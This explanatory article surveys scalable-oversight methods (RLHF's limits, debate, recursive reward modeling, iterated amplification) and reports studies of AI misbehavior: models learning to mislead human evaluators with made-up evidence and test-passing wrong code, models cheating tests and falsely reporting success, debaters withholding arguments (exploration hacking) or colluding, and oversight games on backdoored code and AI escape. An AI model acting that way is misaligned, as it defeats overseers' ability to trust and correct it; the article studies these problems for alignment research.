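# Debate and recursive reward modeling for tasks too hard for people to evaluate

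## Why does human feedback fail on hard tasks, and what did the 2023 survey say about AI help?

Debate, recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification, all proposed in 2018, are methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot reliably grade. All three rely on the idea that other AI systems can help people judge output they cannot judge alone. The wider problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not evaluate unaided is called scalable oversight. It arises from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard technique for turning a language model into a usable assistant.

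### How RLHF works

RLHF has three steps. First, people judge samples of a model's output, most often by choosing the better of two answers. Second, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts those judgments by giving every output x a score r(x). A common method treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) and adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Third, the developers train the original model by reinforcement learning to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce nonsense that scores well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this happens because the reward model assigns a value to any string of text, and only a tiny fraction of possible strings mean anything to a person.

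Training on human feedback is appealing because people can often recognize good work that they could not produce or define in a formula. But the training rewards whatever the reward model scores highly, and the reward model learns to predict what people approve of, which is only an indirect measure of quality. If people approve of the wrong things, nothing else in the training corrects the error.

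Developers can do without human judgment for some tasks. A program can check every step of a formal proof or run software against a set of tests, and developers can then train on the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this method separately as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But no program can establish whether a long research report found the right literature or drew a sensible conclusion, and experts disagree too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judging such reports agreed on a label only 55.0% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 68.44% agreement among three experts on another set of 200 reports, though the two rates are not directly comparable because the scoring differed.

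RLHF can still work on a task when people disagree about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy", and notes that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can correctly judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what the criteria are. RLHF has trouble with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is *systematically* wrong, because the reward model learns to predict systematic errors, while random ones tend to average out over thousands of labels.

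### The survey's diagnosis

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the known problems of RLHF into two kinds. Better methodology could address the "tractable" problems within RLHF, while developers could overcome the "fundamental" ones only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

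One sentence in the survey, which appears in both the main text and an appendix, is missing a "not". It says that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but the next sentence advises developers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF or to compensate for them with other safety measures. The closing discussion gives the intended meaning, which is that better methods can alleviate some fundamental problems "even though they cannot be fully solved by RLHF".

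One fundamental problem is that people cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well, even with perfect information and extended time. According to the appendix, human intelligence and cognitive capacity are limited, so nobody should expect people to evaluate a superhuman model properly on complex tasks. A solution would have to stop using human feedback in the way RLHF does. Another fundamental problem is that people can be misled, so a model can game their evaluations. The appendix attributes this to human fallibility, which "cannot fully be overcome, especially against optimization pressure from the learned policy" (the model under training). A person who makes occasional mistakes can grade ordinary work tolerably well, but is much worse at grading work that thousands of rounds of training have shaped to win that person's approval.

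Casper and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of judging hard tasks from related problems that they consider tractable. Evaluators make careless mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and better working conditions help. Evaluators also sometimes lack information they need. In one experiment the survey recounts, people watched a flat image of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same as grasping on the screen. More information would solve that problem, but it would not help a person who has all the relevant information and still cannot tell whether the work is right.

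### What evaluators miss

The survey by Casper and colleagues drew its main evidence on difficult tasks from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). It cites the paper for the finding that evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. In the study's clearest test, some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and other labelers listed every flaw they could find. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could also see eight critiques written by a language model. The instructions told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the experiment doesn't quite show what people miss after a full and careful reading.

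There was less evidence on the second problem in 2023, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) has since added some. The researchers trained small language models of about 7 billion parameters with ordinary RLHF on two tasks with known answers: questions about long passages, and programming problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from judgments on that same task and one from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they used a stand-in for human checking that rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests. Then 45 people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

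| Training setup | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Human judgments in error | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Actual correctness barely rose. After training, the question-answering model made up evidence that people found more convincing, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled, incorrect code that still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause.

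A defender of RLHF could attribute the evaluators' errors to lack of time, which the survey lists as a tractable problem. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program. This explanation is more plausible for the questions, where the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), than for the programs, where evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests but did worse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can exploit evaluators' weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain with unlimited time.

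Later evidence supports this. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a recheck of 30 agent runs that human annotators had all marked as successful, and counts 8 of them as failures under its own guidelines. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. Both models are much stronger than Wen's. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about the rest, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

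### The survey's passage on AI help

The three 2018 proposals all try to strengthen the human evaluator. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. In recursive reward modeling, people train each new agent on feedback they give with help from earlier agents. In iterated amplification, a model learns to match what a person can do with help from copies of the current model, and the process repeats. Saunders and colleagues treat all three as versions of one idea, which they say assumes that evaluating the helper's work is easier than evaluating the original task. For example, checking a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

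Casper and colleagues discuss AI help in a single paragraph. It names recursive reward modeling and debate as research agendas but doesn't explain or test either, and it does not discuss iterated amplification by name. Next to debate it cites a 2023 method by Du and colleagues in which several copies of a model discuss a question and revise their answers. That method has no judge, so its results provide little evidence about whether debate helps a judge. A footnote elsewhere in the survey lists debate and recursive reward modeling among the "more challenging alignment problems" that RLHF was meant to lay the groundwork for. The survey's doubts are therefore about AI feedback in general and may not apply to a particular protocol.

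The 2023 survey says that AI tools can amplify human abilities, and that automated feedback is cheaper and more practical because it needs fewer people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. People liked the summaries of a model trained on AI labels exactly as often as those of a model trained on human labels. Reddit summaries are easy to judge, however, so the experiment shows that AI can replace people on tasks they could already judge well. The survey doesn't distinguish this from helping people judge tasks that are too hard for them, which the experiment didn't test. It adds that even automated feedback depends on people, who write the training data and the prompts.

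AI feedback also has drawbacks. People often disagree with it, up to 10% of the time in a study by Perez and colleagues, 46% in a second study and 22% in a third. The last two figures look less alarming when compared with how often people disagree with one another.

The 46% comes from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), in which people and ChatGPT sorted 20,000 statements into true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Their labels matched on 54% of the statements, but two human annotators agreed with each other on only 60.5%. Most of the mismatches between people and ChatGPT also involved the vague "neither" category. People and ChatGPT gave opposite true/false labels on about 11% of statements, close to the 11.7% on which the two human annotators contradicted each other.

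The 22% is the share of comparisons between summaries on which Lee and colleagues' AI labels disagreed with human preferences. The labels agreed on the other 78%, while human labelers agree with one another on 73–77% of such comparisons. The test somewhat favored the AI because it kept only comparisons on which the human labeler had been confident. On helpful and harmless dialogue, which the 2024 version of the paper also covers, the best agreement rates were 69.1% and 72.1%, respectively.

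These percentages are weak evidence about hard tasks because they treat human labels as the standard, and those labels are unreliable when people can't evaluate the task well. An AI judge would disagree with people if it corrected their errors, but also if it introduced its own.

The second drawback is that machines can share failures that people do not have. The survey's example is adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to trigger a mistake. Copies of one model may all fail on the same input because they do not differ in background as human graders do. Bowkis and colleagues extend the point to research by AI agents, where shared weights and training data can cause correlated errors across many results that seem separate.

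Recent studies suggest that AI help can make people worse judges, a drawback the survey's paragraph leaves out. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. AI-written explanations made them faster, but also more reliant on the answers and worse at spotting wrong ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and seldom changed their own ratings. In the 2022 summary experiment, however, critiques made people better judges. One plausible reason is that a critique gives readers something to check against the answer, whereas an explanation gives them a reason to accept it.

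### The bootstrapping problem

Casper and colleagues conclude that how far AI feedback can safely add to human feedback "remains uncertain". They also say that AI feedback cannot in theory be a comprehensive solution to alignment because of the bootstrapping problem, which is that someone must ensure that the AI system giving the feedback is itself aligned. They give this argument in one clause, and the fuller version is roughly as follows.

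1. People can trust a system that learned from AI feedback only if they can trust the feedback.
2. They can trust the feedback only if they know that the AI system behind it is aligned.
3. Their evidence for that must come either from more AI feedback or from somewhere else.
4. If it comes from more AI feedback, the same question arises about the system that gave it, and the series can neither go on forever nor loop back on itself.
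5. So trust must rest at some point on something other than AI feedback.

The argument works against a scheme that relies entirely on AI feedback, but not against one that starts with a system simple enough for people to check directly and then moves up in small steps, with each system helping to verify the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan and raise a separate objection, that unnoticed errors can pass from one step to the next even if no system is sabotaging the work.

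The second premise is also too strong, because a helper does not have to be trustworthy if the person can check its claims. Someone who reads "the third paragraph gives the wrong date" can look at the third paragraph, even if they don't trust the critic. Debate relies on this kind of checking, since the judge is meant to trust neither side. The premise applies again once the claims become too difficult to check. The bootstrapping problem therefore rules out, at most, a complete solution. Partial help is still possible, and how much AI can help is an empirical question.

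Casper and colleagues instead recommend defense in depth, which means using several safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated. If two checks each miss one dangerous output in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same outputs, the second check adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail together by comparing seven of them across seven failure modes. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that uncorrelated measures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are not unique to RLHF. In AI-assisted judging, for example, a critic built from the same base model as the system it criticizes may well have the same blind spots.

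## How does debate let a weak judge settle a hard question?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI systems compete for the judge's verdict. The judge does not have to trust either system.

### The game

A debate between two systems, Alice and Bob, runs as follows.

1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each of them states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
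3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

Developers would run this game on many questions and use reinforcement learning to make each debater better at winning. The same network can play both sides so that neither is much stronger, as in the programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves. People would judge some of the debates, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would judge the rest. After training, users can skip the debate and just read the opening answer.

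The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, liars will usually lose, and training will favor honest answers even to questions the judge could not answer alone. The claim is empirical and could hold for some judges and questions but not others.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

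Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

A complete answer would cover every point for and against every destination, and every reply to each point. This tree of arguments is too large for anyone to read, and the debate follows only one path through it. The path is still good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters choose their best move at every turn. If Bob's strongest objection fails, his weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who cannot judge any individual move in a professional game of Go can count the score at the end and learn which player is probably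 better.

This requires stricter rules than an ordinary discussion. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, however many others remain. That rule suits arguments that depend on every point, but it is awkward for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where debaters would have to say how confident they are in each piece.

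Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that half in the same way.

| Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
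| 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 1 prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the claim before it and, at the end, whether 15 is prime. If a total is false, at least one of its two counts is false, since two true counts would add up to the true total, so Bob always has one to pick. If Alice had said six and split her count truthfully, Bob would have had nothing to attack. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 splits. But Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know which of the two counts is wrong.

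### What the theorem proves

To show how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that outputs yes or no in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. How much H can settle about a question q depends on how much help it gets.

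| Help for the judge | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| Alice makes one statement x | there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Bob replies with y | there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating statements | there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … for which H accepts | PSPACE |

In P, the judge answers alone. In NP, the judge checks an answer that someone else found, as a person can check a finished sudoku. Ordinary RLHF is at this level because it needs people to recognize good work when they see it. If the number of statements can grow with the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

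According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that every question in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of the kind in the table's last row. Alice chooses the values in the "there is" statements and Bob chooses those in the "for every" statements, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

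Optimal play means that both debaters always find the best move, however much computation it takes. The theorem also assumes that the judge, H, never makes a mistake and can be chosen to suit the problem. Developers have much less choice about how people reason. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does show that, in principle, debate can settle hard questions even with a weak judge.

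If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to inspect only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. For example, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, Alice's result for that step and the two values she used to compute it, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s steps.

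According to the paper, a debate over a million-bit input takes around 20 bits, whatever the problem. By the paper's own formula, that is right only if the computation has about as many steps as the input has bits. A computation with a million cubed steps would still take only about 63 bits. But Bob has to find the wrong step, and someone judging an argument in ordinary language would need more than three bits of context.

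Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels of the pen strokes. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

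In those games the liar had to name a digit in advance, and the judge compared only the two named digits. When the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are easier to compare with the judge's unaided accuracy, and they still show a gain. But the experiment did not test whether training makes debaters honest, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and picked their moves with a search program that had full access to the judge.

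### Debate's reply to the bootstrapping problem

Debate is meant to work without an aligned helper. Each debater earns its reward by exposing the other, so neither needs to be trustworthy. As long as Bob is trying to win, he has a reason to point out Alice's lies, whatever else he wants. Trust then depends on the rules and on the judge's ability to check the final step. This requires a zero-sum reward. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on consistent lies.

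Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else this reply needs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent would work in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and debate and retraining would continue throughout its use. The argument depends on several assumptions:

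- The debaters try out the arguments that would win. A debater could instead avoid a strong counterargument on purpose so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking.
- Training converges to a state in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
- A dishonest debater cannot win with a false argument that nobody is able to refute.
- Small errors in the parts of an argument do not overturn its conclusion.
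- Judges are not systematically wrong about the small claims that reach them.
- The stakes are low enough that a few errors cannot cause a disaster, because debate only limits how often the system errs.

Training might not converge even if the models do not deliberately resist it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start losing to a debater that lies again. Exploration hacking is more troubling because it brings back part of the bootstrapping problem. If both debaters held back the same counterarguments, the judge would never see them, and training might still appear to have converged. Someone therefore has to show that the debaters are trying to win, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how. The problem also affects the judge, because a model would simulate the human verdicts and could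 misrepresent them, possibly in collusion with the debaters.

Debate therefore needs an accurate judge and debaters that play to win, but the debaters do not have to be aligned. Buhl and colleagues consider this progress, because passing up reward is easier to define than scheming. However, they do not think anyone can make a strong safety case this way yet.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

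Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on experiments with human debaters and human judges. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose mistake neither side could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A small change to the prime example shows how it works. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and says that neither contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong somewhere. But to say which of her two claims is false, he would have to know which range contains a factor, and there is no known fast way to find out. If he guesses at every split, he will almost certainly end up with a small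 range that Alice is right about.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob could probably convince the judge that his test is the better argument. They worry more about the physics questions they studied, on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string, where false arguments looked much like honest ones. The judge cannot side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Even when Alice is dishonest, almost every step the judge checks is right, as every step would be if she were honest.

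The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, people can trust debate only on problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. That is close to the level of ordinary human feedback. Debate could still help with arguments too long for a person to follow alone, if the arguments are short compared with the computation spent on training or if they would fail only with many flaws.

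### Estimating where the flaw might be

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in a form people can check, but then debate would no longer save the work of spelling out every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its subclaims. Alice earns a reward if she predicted the direction of the difference. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

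Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a quarter. If she uses the same trick again, his error falls to at most a sixteenth. Alice earns little because her reward depends on showing where Bob is wrong, and she doesn't know which subclaim is false.

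Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice gets at least a certain average reward against any Bob, if she can solve her own subclaims and her argument is stable in a sense defined below. They also prove that for any Alice, some Bob can hold her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she has to be right nearly always to earn the full minimum. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims per step. That is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten, so each step must have few subclaims. The proof constructs this Bob from the true answers, which nobody could do in practice, so it shows that a good Bob exists but training would still have to find him.

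An argument is stable if small errors in its parts make little difference to its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 99 steps that must all be right, a single error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 99.

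If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a limit on the protocol's usefulness rather than its safety, because false arguments lose whether or not they are stable. The limit is still serious because one bad step can invalidate a proof. They suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and using debate for the rest. The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on some of them. The theory is still new, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

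Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a part at random for the next round. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counted must then be false examples, so a random pick from them has at least that chance of finding one. If she instead says that only 50 support it, a single false example would change the result, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

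With three levels of such splits, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly catch it. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or about 970,000. Unlike the prover-estimator result, this guarantee holds for every individual question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

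Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks people for verdicts and uses no knowledge of how they reach them. Any such protocol therefore needs robust arguments, as these two do. If every step of an argument must be right, debating it takes about as much work as checking all of it.

### Does the theory describe systems that learn?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of this work analyzes a game with a known judge, although debate is meant to be a training method. They also think worst-case complexity is the wrong way to model what AI systems do better than people, because no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably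 learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

In their model, debaters answer a series of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. The researchers count how many answers are wrong. In one constructed example, opposed debaters with optimal strategies can be wrong half the time indefinitely, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The researchers suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of learning the truth, and the bootstrapping problem arises because nobody can assume that debaters have this goal.

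Lechner and colleagues' result on judging errors is harder to dismiss. They show that if debaters who learn from a perfect judge make at most d mistakes, k false verdicts can raise that number to the order of k times d, even if the debaters cooperate. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each question, k false labels add only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. Debaters who learn from a judge who is rarely wrong could therefore make many more mistakes than the judge does.

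## How do recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification build up a judge's ability?

In recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification, people train an AI system for a harder task with help from systems that have already learned easier ones. Unlike the two systems that help the judge in a debate, these systems aren't trying to beat each other.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a series of agents.

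1. People train the first agent, A₁, with feedback they give unaided, as in ordinary RLHF.
2. A₁ helps them evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, and their feedback trains A₂.
3. The process repeats, so each agent A(k−1) helps people evaluate the next one, A(k).

A₁ helps with evaluation, for example by summarizing long documents, and people must be able to judge its work without help. Later agents might solve subproblems or interpret what is happening inside the agent being trained. As the series goes on, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and leave more of the details to agents they have come to trust.

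The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from their feedback, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the second assumption, because checking whether "yes" is the right answer can take as much work as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again if people also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But the obfuscated arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiments were also explanations, and the debaters could not find the flaws in them.

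One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take too long, so helpers summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the helpers with ordinary feedback. People then use the helpers' reports to score the novel.

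The split into subtasks has to cover everything that matters. Suppose no helper checks whether the novel is original. The agent could take its plot and characters from a published bestseller, and every helper would still give it an excellent report. The person would then give the novel a high score, so training would reward the copying. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent could propose a way to split the evaluation and another could point out what it leaves out. That would help with ordinary oversights, but if the second agent also missed originality, people who had never thought about it might not notice.

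### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a cycle in which a model keeps learning from a person who uses copies of it.

1. A person gets a hard question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
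4. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and the model learns only simple answers. The person then uses those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

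Suppose a person has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. They could ask copies of the model which design costs less, which is more useful and what might go wrong with each. The question about usefulness could be split further into questions about delays, capacity and which neighborhoods each design serves. The person still has to make value judgments, such as how much construction noise a faster line is worth, and the model is meant to learn these along with the facts. The method only needs a person with several copies of the model to do somewhat better than one copy alone, even if they divide the work inefficiently.

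Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network. In another puzzle, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. Twelve shuffles are 6 shuffles done twice, and 6 are 3 done twice, so a model that has learned the answers for 3 shuffles can help produce the answers for 6, and then for 12.

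The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But the demonstrations came from a hand-written program instead of a person, and the simplest questions always received correct answers. The experiments show that a model can learn this way without an answer key for the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can break up real tasks.

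### How the methods differ

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification in which reward modeling replaces imitation. In Christiano's version, the model copies the answer that a person reached with help. In recursive reward modeling, the agent looks for whatever a person with help will rate highly, so it can find solutions no person would have thought of, but it can also exploit any remaining errors in that person's judgment.

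If imitation worked perfectly, the final model in iterated amplification would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The outcome of recursive reward modeling is harder to predict because the corresponding tree also contains models trained with reward. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether that tree would be aligned.

In amplification, separate copies of the model answer the subquestions without having to defend a particular answer to the main question, whereas in debate the debaters answer them while each defends a position. The copies therefore have less reason than debaters do to slant an answer, but they also have no opponent with a reason to expose a bad one.

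### Building trust step by step

Leike and colleagues' answer to the bootstrapping problem resembles a mathematical proof by induction. People can check A₁ themselves. If a trustworthy A(k−1) makes people's feedback on A(k) reliable, and reliable feedback produces an aligned agent, then A(k) is trustworthy too. Under those conditions, a trustworthy A₁ leads to a trustworthy A₂, then a trustworthy A₃, and so on.

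In mathematics, each step of an induction preserves truth exactly. Here each step is only approximately right, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. A toy model with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose every agent has an error rate of 2% from its own training, plus a multiple *a* of the error rate of the agent that helped train it:

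error(k) = 2% + a × error(k−1), with error(0) = 0

| Level | a = 0.5 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 51.9% |

If *a* is below 1, the error rate levels off at 2% / (1 − a), however long the series. If *a* is above 1, the errors grow until the help is worthless. The two cases look similar after two levels, so an experiment with one or two levels is weak evidence about how a long series will behave. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors from growing by using groups of agents, or by training agents to look for one another's mistakes.

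In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the rates for each step. For example, if each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each case.

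The estimated rates for single links come from four games between language models, in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. The table shows the calculated success rates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. At that gap, the stronger player should win about ten of every eleven contests.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
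|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, though it is much higher than the other rates. The single-step results for debate were more encouraging. On a test of common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judges. In Backdoor Code, extra strength helped the attackers much more than the overseers, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked.

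Engels and colleagues calculated that, in some hypothetical games, using a chain of overseers instead of a single step would raise the success rate from about 5% to about 95%. But adding steps does not seem to help if the opponent has the advantage even against an equally strong overseer. They did not run any actual chains, and their calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false if a flaw passed from one overseer to the next.

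### Summaries built from summaries

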